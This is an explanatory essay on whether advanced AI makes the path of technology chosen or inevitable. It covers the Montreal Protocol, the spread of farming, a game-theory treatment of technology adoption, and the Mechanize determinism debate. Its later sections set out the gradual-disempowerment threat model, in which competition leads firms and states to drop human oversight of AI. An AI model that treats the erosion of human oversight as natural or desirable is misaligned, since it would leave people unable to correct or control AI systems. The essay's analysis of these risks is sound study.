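# Does advanced AI make the path of technology more chosen or more inevitable?

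## What it means for a technology's path to be chosen

The path of a technology is the course it takes from invention into general use. People can choose that path by deciding on it together, as governments did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Competition can also settle it, because those who decline a technology lose ground to those who adopt it. Farming spread this way, without anyone deciding that humanity should take it up. Scholars have long argued over whether collective decisions or competition matters more. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could help rivals agree on what to adopt, but it could also make their rivalry fiercer.

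### The ozone treaty and the spread of farming

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap and useful, especially for refrigeration, when twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to limit them. World production of the substances the treaty covers then exceeded 1.8 million tonnes a year, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone*. Production had fallen sharply by 2010, and 197 countries had ratified the treaty by its twenty-fifth anniversary. But illegal trade made up a fifth of the global CFC trade by the late 1990s, according to *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*, from EIA, a group that campaigns against environmental crime. The ozone layer has still improved. The WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the least severe in over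 two decades, with a peak deficit more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. One mild season is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because polar weather also affects these figures. The fall in production is more direct evidence, because the treaty controls production.

Farming spread without any such decision. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, explains its spread by competition over land. Farming fed more people from the same area than hunting and gathering did, so farming communities grew larger. As they grew, they fought foragers for territory and tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the transition humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake,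 since no one had chosen it.

Ancient DNA from Europe supports the displacement part of this account. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated farmers and foragers who move, mate, compete and sometimes learn from each other, and compared the results with dated sites and the ancestry of 618 Neolithic individuals. Farming advanced at about one kilometre a year, but this speed revealed little about how it spread. Ancestry was more informative, because if many foragers had learned to farm, their descendants would make up much of the later population. Early-farmer ancestry in Neolithic Europe instead exceeds 75%, and the simulations fit the data only if fewer than 0.1% of farmers converted a forager in any year. Farming therefore spread mostly through the expansion of the farmers themselves, with little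 adoption by foragers.

In Anatolia, from which farming entered Europe, local foragers took up cultivation themselves, so the change there may have been much more like a decision. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, describe a farming frontier south of Denmark that stood still for over a thousand years, and episodes in Japan when people went back to hunting and gathering. They fitted a mathematical model of the two populations but considered only outcomes in which farmers survive, so their results are not evidence that farmers had to win in these places. In the model's general form, both populations can persist when contact with farmers kills or drives off few foragers, but above a certain rate of loss, only the farmers remain. Competitive pressure, the loss an actor suffers by declining a technology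 that its rivals adopt, varies in strength, and when it is weak, both ways of life may survive.

The claim about health holds better in some regions than in others. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review in which 14 analyses from several continents found that stature declined when farming began. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022) also points to relatively poor health among early European farmers. But stature held steady or rose in some places, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes changes that varied by region, with no sharp break between foragers and farmers in many of them.

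Farming also tended to make it hard to return to foraging. *Spread of the cycles* argues that fields and pasture persist in the landscape and leave less land for foragers, so farming would have spread even where foraging was equally productive. A state that is very hard to reverse once reached is called a lock-in. The Japanese episodes suggest that this lock-in took hold slowly and unevenly.

### The test

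A technology's path is chosen if the main actors were really able to act together and the path would have been different had they wanted it to be. It is inevitable if it would have been roughly the same whatever they wanted. Governments in 1987 were able to act together and did, but Stone Age foragers and farmers were not. Even if nearly all of them had preferred foraging, they had no way to hold one another to it, and any group that planted crops would have outgrown its neighbours.

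This makes farming inevitable in the sense that other ways of life were physically possible, but people lacked the means to keep to them. Better coordination, in which several actors adjust what they do so that all avoid an outcome none of them wants, might have changed the history of farming. It could not have made a difference if the laws of physics had allowed only one workable design.

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes it in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The comparison is with the world that the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began, if they could. A path that is inevitable in this sense can still turn out well. Choosing a path can also have harmful results, as it did when countries gave up CFCs and manufacturers turned in part to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. According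 to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), governments had to agree in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment, to cut those too. Choosing well requires knowing the consequences as well as being able to coordinate, and Assadi leaves open whether people can know enough.

Under this test, a compromise counts as chosen even if it fully satisfies nobody. Suppose one state wants to ban a kind of drone, another wants no limits at all, and they settle on a licensing system. Neither got the world it wanted, but both preferred the deal to having none, and if they had wanted something else, they could have agreed on that instead. Assadi counts any path within this "bargaining range" of the dominant actors as chosen. Competition doesn't by itself make a path unchosen either, since a society may deliberately set up markets or elections because it likes what rivalry among firms or politicians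 produces.

### Five things that can be chosen or not

Disputes over whether a technology was inevitable often conflate five separate questions: whether it arrives at all, when, in what order relative to other technologies, in what form, and for what use. People may have a great deal of influence over one of these even if they have none over another.

Arrival is the hardest to judge, because nobody can rerun history. The essay *No True Scotland* collects examples of premodern societies that took surprisingly different technological paths, and treats them as a sign that more paths were open than people tend to assume. It also considers the objection that we may learn little from such cases about a modern economy in which every firm and state watches the others.

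When a technology arrives can vary even if its arrival is inevitable. Farming reached Denmark, but only after a long halt to the south. We can't tell from the dates alone whether anyone chose that delay.

The order in which technologies arrive matters when one protects against another. Wikipedia's *Differential technological development* (2006) describes a strategy of delaying harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that guard against the harm. A forum post, *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, shows how easily order and timing are confused. Someone who would like a major advance in AI or synthetic biology to come in 50 years rather than 5 may want certain safeguards to exist first, the change to come gradually, or the advance simply to be further off. A delay serves the first aim only if the safeguards are built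 in the meantime.

The ozone treaty was a choice about a technology's form. Manufacturers kept making refrigerators but changed the chemical inside them. Even if mechanical cooling was inevitable, it would not follow that CFCs were. People can also choose how a technology is used. In Assadi's example, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power but withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both uses rely on the same physics, and the agency tries to govern what people do with it.

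### Why rivals adopt what neither wants

Farming groups could not have agreed to stop, but modern states can at least talk, and they still often fail to hold back. A simple game shows why. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a new technology. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
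| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 4 by adopting. If B adopts, A gets 1 by refraining and 2 by adopting. A does better by adopting whatever B does, and B reasons in the same way. Both therefore adopt and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the simplest case of a collective action problem, in which the person who acts gets the gain while others bear part of the harm, so a group of sensible actors does worse than it could.

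The trap depends on the payoffs. If joint adoption were worth 5 to each state, both would adopt without regret, and many useful technologies are surely like that.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose the states face the same choice every year, and each refrains until the other adopts, then adopts permanently. A state that adopts first gets 4 instead of 3 that year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. Let *d* be the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. Refraining is at least as good as adopting if 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/2. So a state will refrain if it cares at least half as much about next year as about this one and expects the other to refrain too. But the threat of later punishment does not deter adoption if a single adoption settles the contest for good.

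Monitoring matters because it affects how long cheating goes unnoticed. If B needs two years to discover that A has cheated, A gains the extra 1 twice, and *d* has to be at least about 0.71. With a four-year delay, *d* has to be at least about 0.84. Penalties work even in a single round. If every adopter pays a fine of more than 1, each side does better by refraining, whatever the other side does. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 2 to have the same effect.

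None of this requires a world government. Assadi cites an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, who stopped overfishing in the 1970s by agreeing on rules among themselves. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots far enough apart not to interfere with each other, drew lots for starting places, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at each. They also policed the rules themselves, because an intruder would be taking someone's place for the day and that person had good reason to notice. States that build weapons or train AI systems are much harder to watch than boats in a bay, and AI could raise or lower any of the numbers in the game.

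The game also assumes that both sides know the payoffs, but each side often has private information about its strength or intentions that the other cannot check. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, uses war as the example. If two states agreed on who would probably win, they could divide the stakes to match and avoid fighting. But the United States, for instance, might have to reveal how to destroy its nuclear forces in order to prove that they could survive a first strike, and a leader's resolve is even harder to prove.

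A commitment problem can prevent a bargain even when neither side is hiding anything. It arises when a party cannot bind itself now to keep a promise that it will later benefit from breaking. Suppose two states agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the other offers it 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources would make the favoured state stronger, and nothing would stop it from coming back for more. Two firms in the same position would sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it, but no court can enforce an agreement between sovereign states.

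### Advanced AI and delegation

Advanced AI ranges from the agents of late 2026, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Assadi defines as AI able to do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than people can. Delegation means letting such a system make decisions that a person or institution used to make. A minister who reads an AI's advice before deciding whether to place an order has delegated little, but one who lets the system place it has delegated that decision, even with the right to cancel the order.

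Delegation can go much further than a single order. Leaders might hand parts of a negotiation to AI assistants, which Assadi thinks could help them avoid some mistakes of judgement and temper. In the most extreme case, AGI systems might do most of the useful work, make the most important decisions and enforce the law. On Assadi's account, even that future could count as chosen, provided some group of people had once decided what goals to give the systems.

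### Four positions

There are four main views about where this leads. The first is a form of technological determinism, the family of views that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. On this view, physics and economic incentives fix the path. The automation company Mechanize argues for it in an essay called "The future of AI is already written", which Drago quotes and rejects in *Technocalvinism*. The second view is that AI will intensify competition until people lose their influence over economy, culture and state without any sudden takeover, a process called gradual disempowerment. The third, more hopeful view is that AI will make deliberate choice possible for the first time, perhaps by helping to bring about one of the three conditions that Assadi thinks could hold competition back: a world government, strong coordination among many states,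 or a lasting advantage of defence over attack. People who hold the fourth view put less weight on the machines than on the societies around them, and expect institutions and public reaction to determine what people build and how they use it.

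## The view that physics and incentives fix the path

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, argue that humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever people decide. This is a strong form of technological determinism. They compare civilisation to a stream that still reaches the valley floor when people put barriers in its way.

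Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover this map of prerequisites, which players of strategy games call a tech tree, rather than design it. As evidence, they point out that inventors often arrive at the same device at about the same time without knowing of each other, and that societies with no contact with each other developed similar tools and institutions.

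Governments have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues think this was easy because coal, gas and dams did nearly the same job. They believe governments can delay, but never forgo, a technology that has no good substitute and brings a large, quick advantage.

Barnett and colleagues argue that this description fits AI that replaces workers. A person using a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. In their view, the same reasoning applies to almost every job, so firms and countries that automate fully will outcompete those that only give their workers better tools. An AI company can therefore either hasten full automation or leave it to others. They would hasten it, because they expect it to bring great wealth and much longer lives.

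### Simultaneous invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it, the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. Kevin Kelly argued similarly in The Technium that if a discovery is bound to happen, it should hardly matter who makes it.

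These cases show that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but not whether it depended on what people wanted. Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law, with the same customers in view. To learn whether a society could have declined the telephone, one would have to change what the society wanted. Production of CFCs, by contrast, fell in the 1990s because governments had agreed to cut it, even though any competent chemical firm could have gone on making them.

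The historical record is also lopsided. Historians can count inventions that two people made independently much more easily than those that nobody pursued because nobody would pay for them or because of legal obstacles.

Simultaneous invention makes it nearly pointless for a single inventor or firm to refuse to build a technology. Suppose ten laboratories could build a system, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With thirty laboratories, it is about 4%. If one rule binds them all, restraint depends instead on a single decision and its enforcement. So Barnett and colleagues have good reason to think that full automation would go ahead without their company, but it doesn't follow that it would go ahead if the main powers agreed to stop it.

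Some inventions appear soon after they become possible, but others take much longer. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained the model. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who describes in Asterisk magazine a tree of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, found that technologies do depend on earlier ones, but that some appeared very long after they became possible. Craftsmen were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and water clocks are even older. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks.

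### Societies that had no contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless had in common: irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around public squares, dyed cotton, currency, monumental stone buildings, a monarch, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. They infer that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution. Similarly, vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

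The wheel is an awkward case for them. They include it among the things that distant civilisations developed independently, but Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys and did not use them for transport. The Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long and had no carts to run on it. Some historians say this was because there were no animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that people can push a barrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Llamas lived far from Mexico, so they are weak evidence about the Aztecs, but his point about barrows is fair.

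People can evidently know a principle for centuries without putting it to what looks like its most valuable use. It is less clear that they could keep doing so alongside rivals who did use it that way. The Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either, and wheeled transport remained in use after the Spanish introduced it.

Matthijs Maas, who has collected many premodern cases of divergence, argues in *No True Scotland* that if people count a society as a civilisation only when it has monuments, roads and standing armies, it is circular to marvel that civilisations all have them. Cahokia, in North America, grew into a complex and dominant society without writing. Sailors in the Marshall Islands made navigational charts out of sticks. The Neolithic Britons who raised Silbury Hill, a mound about as old and as large as the pyramids of Giza, lived close to subsistence. Stone also lasts better than other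 materials, so a survey of what is left tends to make past societies look more alike than they were. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

Maas's cases are weaker evidence against a narrower claim by the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change became much more predictable once capitalist markets began to guide it. He thought scholars could therefore say more about its path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what set off the industrial revolution, which makes it hard to say which earlier technologies led towards it and which were dead ends. This is a good reason to keep studying the premodern cases. But modern states may still have much less freedom than Cahokia had, and how much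 less depends on how hard they compete.

### Competition as a filter

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a more careful form of determinism, called military–economic adaptationism. Governments and firms may choose technologies out of religious belief, habit or error, but those that choose badly become poorer and weaker. In time their rivals conquer them, displace them or frighten them into imitation. Over many decisions, competition can therefore shape which technologies survive without dictating any single choice.

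Suppose, for example, that 5% of the world's people live in societies that use some technology, and that these societies grow 1% a year faster than the others. After *t* years, the ratio of users to non-users is (5/95) × 1.01*ᵗ*. The users' share is about 12% after one century, 51% after three and 95% after six, although nobody in the other societies has changed their mind. If the advantage is only 0.1% a year, the same change takes ten times as long.

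Dafoe can therefore accept much of what critics of determinism have found. A historian who studies one factory over ten years will mostly see people arguing and choosing, while one who compares continents over a thousand years will mostly see the choices that lasted. Under pressure from Western powers in the nineteenth century, Japan quickly unified and modernised, while China's central government gradually lost control. Both countries eventually industrialised, but the difference mattered greatly to the people who lived through it.

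The calculation assumes that the other 95% leave the users alone. If they take more than 1% a year off the users' growth, for instance by refusing to trade with them, the users' share shrinks instead. So competition settles the outcome only if those who would rather do without the technology can't act together, and the filter does not determine whether they can.

Filtering also works best when there are many competitors. Good and bad luck roughly cancel out among a hundred small societies, but with only three great powers, one lost war may decide which way of life spreads, whether or not it is the more efficient one. Competition also leaves some large differences unexplained. Gunpowder came from China, and armies throughout Eurasia used it expertly, yet by the 1700s Europeans had developed the technology further than anyone else. Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*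 that competition alone cannot explain this.

### Rivalry and the speed of adoption

If competition drives adoption, states should take up technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly change in the logarithm of units per person, such as kilometres of railway per person. They stopped counting a technology once it was out of date, so that a fall in telegrams after the telephone arrived would not look like a failure to adopt.

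Their measure of rivalry is how evenly power is spread. Each state has a share of the world's population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. Let π*ᵢ* be the average of state *i*'s six shares, and *n* the number of states. The concentration of power is then

√[(Σπ*ᵢ*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

which is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. Milner and Solstad reason that a state in a more equal world is more likely to face a serious challenge, so low concentration means fierce competition.

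In the model, a government also faces firms that would lose from a new technology and consumers who would gain. It chooses a level of support *s*, from obstruction near 0 to full backing at 1, that maximises 3*V*(*s*) + *g*f(*s*) + *g*c(*s*). Here *V* is the expected payoff from a dispute with another state, which rises as the country adopts more of the technology. *V* is multiplied by three because the government, the firms and the consumers all want the country to withstand a challenge. *g*f and *g*c are the technology's direct effects on firms and on consumers. When challenges become more likely, extra support does more to raise *V*, so the government chooses a higher *s*. But as long as both groups have some influence over the government, *s* never reaches 1, so foreign pressure increases support for the technology without forcing the government to back it fully.

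The data fit this prediction. Across 82,567 observations, the coefficient on concentration was −0.336, with a standard error of 0.029. A fall in concentration of one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with a rise in average adoption from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Over a decade, those rates compound to growth of about 52% and 72%. The link became roughly 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which they assumed would be of little help against a foreign rival. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

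The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because concentration has only one value for the whole world in each year. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test with one observation per year, 188 in all. The link remained, though the coefficient shrank from −0.352 to −0.225 once they controlled for the spread of democracy. Something else that changed over the same decades could still explain both trends. The measure of state power also includes steel and energy, which reflect a state's technology, but the result was slightly stronger without them.

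Sweden's railways show more closely how a military threat can change what a state builds. Parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Members had learned nothing new about the technology, since they already knew that trains could carry troops, but defence was now urgent. They soon approved large public investments, and by the early 1870s railway building took almost 15% of government revenue.

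These findings support Dafoe's mechanism, since foreign rivalry seems to push technologies into use despite resistance at home. They fit less well with the view that physics sets the timetable, because steam engines worked just as well in the 1840s, when Sweden was rejecting railways. The findings also apply only to adoption, as Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for the same twenty technologies.

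### Bans and substitutes

Barnett and colleagues describe three failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies censored and licensed printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a back door for the government, but the policy collapsed within five years. In each case, one state or group of states tried to withhold something that other people badly wanted, and the main users had not all agreed to do without it. These cases are good evidence that one side can rarely control a technology alone, but we can learn little from them about what rivals could do together.

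The argument about substitutes is stronger. It fits the ozone treaty well, because manufacturers had other chemicals to turn to. It also helps explain why many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. Drago answers that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy once cost far more than fossil fuels, but governments and investors funded it until it could compete.

This worked partly because of a learning curve, the tendency of a product to get cheaper as its makers produce more of it. Suppose a new product costs four times as much as the established one, and each doubling of its total output cuts its cost by a fifth. After *n* doublings it costs 4 × 0.8*ⁿ* times as much as the old product, if the old product's price stays the same, so it becomes cheaper at the seventh doubling. Somebody has to pay for the expensive early units, and people can choose not to, so a technology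 may lack a substitute today because nobody paid for one twenty years ago.

Drago also complains that no evidence could refute the thesis. If a society goes without some technology, a determinist can always reply that it offered no decisive advantage or that too little time has passed. Barnett and colleagues give the first reply about nuclear power and the second about human cloning, whose competitive benefits they expect to take decades or centuries to appear. Either reply may be right, but together they could explain away almost any refusal unless determinists say in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a refusal would have to last to count against the thesis. Milner and Solstad's test that excludes televisions and cash machines partly does this, because it sorts technologies by their likely strategic value rather than by whether countries adopted them.

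Drago also suggests that people who really thought full automation was inevitable would not need to recruit engineers to bring it about. This objection doesn't apply to Barnett and colleagues, who accept that people can change when automation arrives and want it to come sooner. Drago has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works for individual users.

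### Arrival, timing, order, form and use

The economist Matt Clancy takes a position between the two camps in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, concluding that the timing, sequence and details of technologies could easily have been different, but that the major paradigms would probably turn up sooner or later in some form. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould expected that life would evolve very differently if its history ran again, and Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology in a world where steady improvement is already the rule. Many inventions combine earlier ones, and the number of possible combinations is vast. The 1,550 technologies in Fortier-Dubois's tree alone make about 1.2 million pairs and more than 600 million sets of three. Inventors explore these combinations haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. But the useful combinations may be few, researchers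 can reach the same laws of nature by many routes, and people can look ahead in a way that biological evolution cannot.

Much of this variation comes from accident rather than choice. As far as anyone knows, nobody decided to delay the hourglass for a thousand years. A path that depends on who happened to start first is neither inevitable nor chosen. Examples of divergence therefore count against the view of Barnett and colleagues, but they don't show that societies can choose the path their technology takes.

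Determinists are most convincing when they argue about whether a technology will arrive. A technology is very likely to appear if it is widely useful, has no close substitute and is within reach of many rivals who cannot restrain one another. Barnett and colleagues argue reasonably that full automation meets the first two conditions. But they assume the third, and their evidence about inventors, the Aztecs and one-sided bans has little bearing on it.

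Their case on timing is much weaker. They concede that bans can cause delay, and Milner and Solstad's results suggest that politics can change the speed of adoption by almost a third. Drago adds that Google could have kept the research behind today's language models private but published it, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Drago thinks decisions like these brought general AI decades closer.

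The tech tree also fixes less of the order than Barnett and colleagues suppose. An invention has to come after its prerequisites, but if neither of two inventions depends on the other, either can come first. Two separate chains of five inventions each can be invented in 252 different orders that respect every dependency. Drago's example is computer security, where tools for defence could in principle come before tools for attack.

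Drago and Mechanize disagree most directly about the form AI will take. Drago thinks tools that help workers could keep pace with systems that replace them, perhaps for a long time, because the tools have more customers and so could move along the learning curve faster. Part of this case rested on how poorly AI agents performed in 2025, and that part is weaker now that agents finish much longer tasks alone. The learning-curve argument still stands, but full automation has a learning curve too, and it has far more funding. Mechanize seems to have the stronger case if the market is left to settle the question.

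Use is the most open of the five. In *human agency at stake*, a reply to the Mechanize debate on the forum LessWrong, the user senyakk accepts that automation will come but argues that people still decide where, how fast and for whose benefit. One example is the submarine that Cornelius Drebbel built in 1620, almost two centuries before anyone used such a vessel in combat. But senyakk attributes the delay to missing propulsion and life support, so the example shows an invention ahead of its time rather than a choice about how to use it. The argument about ownership is better. The profits of an automated factory could go to its shareholders, its former workers or the public, and the machinery doesn't determine which. Competition could narrow even this choice if owners can move their factories to whichever country lets them keep the most.

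## The view that AI will intensify competition and erode human choice

Some researchers fear that advanced AI will weaken human influence across society. For example, if owners can move an automated factory to whichever country taxes it least, governments lose some of their say over who gets the profits. They agree with Barnett and colleagues that competition pushes firms and states to automate. But Barnett and colleagues think people never had much control over the path of technology, whereas these researchers think people have some control now and are likely to lose it. The ozone treaty is hard for a determinist to explain, but it fits this view. The governments that signed it in 1987 depended on voters, workers and taxpayers, and these researchers fear that future governments won't.

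Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this process gradual disempowerment. Their argument, which they first published in January 2025, has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
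3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when rich companies use their money to shape the law.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

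Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if developers learned to align AI, that is, to make it do what its developers or users intend. For example, lending software might do exactly what a bank asks, while competition pushes the bank to ask for things that nobody there wanted.

People have influence over institutions that need them, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has to exercise it on purpose. A government can't collect a tax if its clerks refuse to process it, and a general can't fire on a crowd if the gunners go home. Rulers who know this tend to moderate their orders in advance.

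### A bank that wants to keep human approval

Suppose a bank requires an officer to approve every loan, and its managers want to keep this rule. A rival lets an AI system approve loans by itself and answers applicants in seconds, while the bank takes two days. People with good credit, who could borrow anywhere, go to the rival, and the bank gets more of the applicants the rival has turned down. Its costs are also higher. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground in this way to firms that give it up.

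Oversight also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Say the bank decides 1,000 applications a week, each human check costs £30, and each wrong decision costs £5,000. If the AI gets 50 decisions wrong and the officers catch them all, the checks cost £30,000 and save £250,000. If the AI gets only one wrong, the checks still cost £30,000 but save at most £5,000. The officers may well miss that one, because people tend to stop reading closely when nearly every decision is sound. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites Bastani and Cachon (2025) as showing that getting people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable.

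A company can also expand its AI workforce by copying it. The bank needs years to train a good loan officer, but the rival can double its capacity in an afternoon by renting computers to run more copies of the same system. With only modestly lower costs, the rival can therefore take a large share of the market before the bank has time to respond.

Expectations add to the pressure. A graduate who thinks software will do the job in five years has little reason to learn how to judge credit, and the bank has little reason to pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of disinvestment can begin well before the AI is good enough to take over. Ten years later, the bank may still employ somebody to click "approve" on whatever the system recommends, but the experienced officers have retired and the bank couldn't return to real human approval.

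### Firms that see the harm and automate anyway

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a model to find out whether foresight alone would stop firms from automating too much. It has *N* identical firms, and each chooses the share *α* of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the firm *s*. But the worker who loses the job spends less, which costs the whole sector *ℓ* in sales, and only *ℓ*/*N* of that loss falls on the firm responsible. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, at a rate *k*. Whatever its rivals do, a firm earns most by choosing

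*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

although all the firms would earn more if each chose only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suppose for illustration that AI costs 30% of the wage for each job it replaces, so the saving, *s*, is 0.7 of a wage. Workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30% of lost wages from other sources, so the spending the sector loses per automated job, *ℓ*, is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35. With ten firms and *k* set at 1, each firm automates 66.5% of its jobs, although every firm would prefer that they all stop at 35%. Automation would raise each firm's profit by about 6.1% of its original wage bill if they all stopped at 35%, but raises it by only 1.2% at 66.5%. A firm that stopped at 35% while the other nine automated 66.5% would be worse off, by 3.8% of its original wage bill, than if no firm had automated.

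In this model, more competition widens the gap, and a monopolist doesn't over-automate, because it bears the whole loss of sales itself. But the model lets firms choose only once, so it rules out the repeated dealings that can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. It also assumes that displaced workers lose a good part of their income because they lack other jobs or support. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on automation equal to the lost demand closes the gap completely, so the firms are trapped only as long as no government is willing to impose such a tax.

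### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will stay willing. The historian Charles Tilly described how European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men they needed to fight wars. If AI companies supply most of a government's revenue, and machines do most of the fighting and policing, citizens have much less to bargain with.

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, and so has little need to tax its people. Saudi Arabia, for example, does not tax its citizens' wages and has no elected national legislature. Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to come to resemble rentier states. AI could also give these states far more power to watch and persuade people, which would make it harder for citizens to organise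 against them.

A finance minister who hears from the bank's managers might then see little reason to require human approval of loans, because the automated rival pays more tax than the loan officers did. Applicants its software wrongly rejects can complain, but the government no longer relies on their work or their taxes.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described how life might look on a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. People could get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their own group more, so many would feel forced to become full-time activists. Duvenaud also suggested that others might come to see supporting humans as a waste if the same resources could run perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. The second idea is much more speculative than the first, which already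 describes politics in some places where the state hands out most of the money.

### Why economy, culture and state may not check one another

If firms automate too fast, voters can demand a law against it. If the government ignores them, workers can strike, and if that fails, public opinion may still turn against the people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken all of these checks at once. Firms that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, AI-written news and entertainment can change what voters want, and a state that relies on revenue from AI companies has reason to protect them.

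AI could also remove a limit on how far culture can drift from what is good for people. A way of life that left people unable to work tended to die out, because its followers could not support themselves. Once machines do the work, beliefs that are bad for people can spread even if they leave their followers unable to work. Tom Davidson, a researcher who rejects much of the argument, accepts this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. At the bank, staff and customers might come to think of human approval as slow and prejudiced, and stop asking for it.

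Human choice could start to erode while people are still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose the bank's fastest officers let an assistant draft their decisions and sign whatever it writes. If the bank promotes them for their speed, it will end up lending on judgements that none of its staff would have made unaided.

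But systems that affect one another can also support one another. Suppose AI first costs people 10% of their influence over the economy, and each loss, through its effects on the state and culture, causes a further loss *g* times as large. The total loss is then 10%/(1 − *g*). The decline stops at 20% if *g* is 0.5 and at 50% if *g* is 0.8, but people lose all their influence if *g* is 0.9. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that *g* is above zero, but their conclusion depends on *g* being large, and nobody has measured it.

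### Competition among systems that people can copy and modify

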